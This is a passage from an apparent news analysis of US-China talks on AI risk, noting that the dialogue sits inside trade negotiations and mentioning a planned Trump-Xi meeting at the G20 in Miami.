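Bessent has left room for such a deal by saying that the need to manage new risks will grow as AI advances. But the Biden administration's AI talks with China, held in Geneva in May 2024, never had a second round. Because the new dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts still to settle. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
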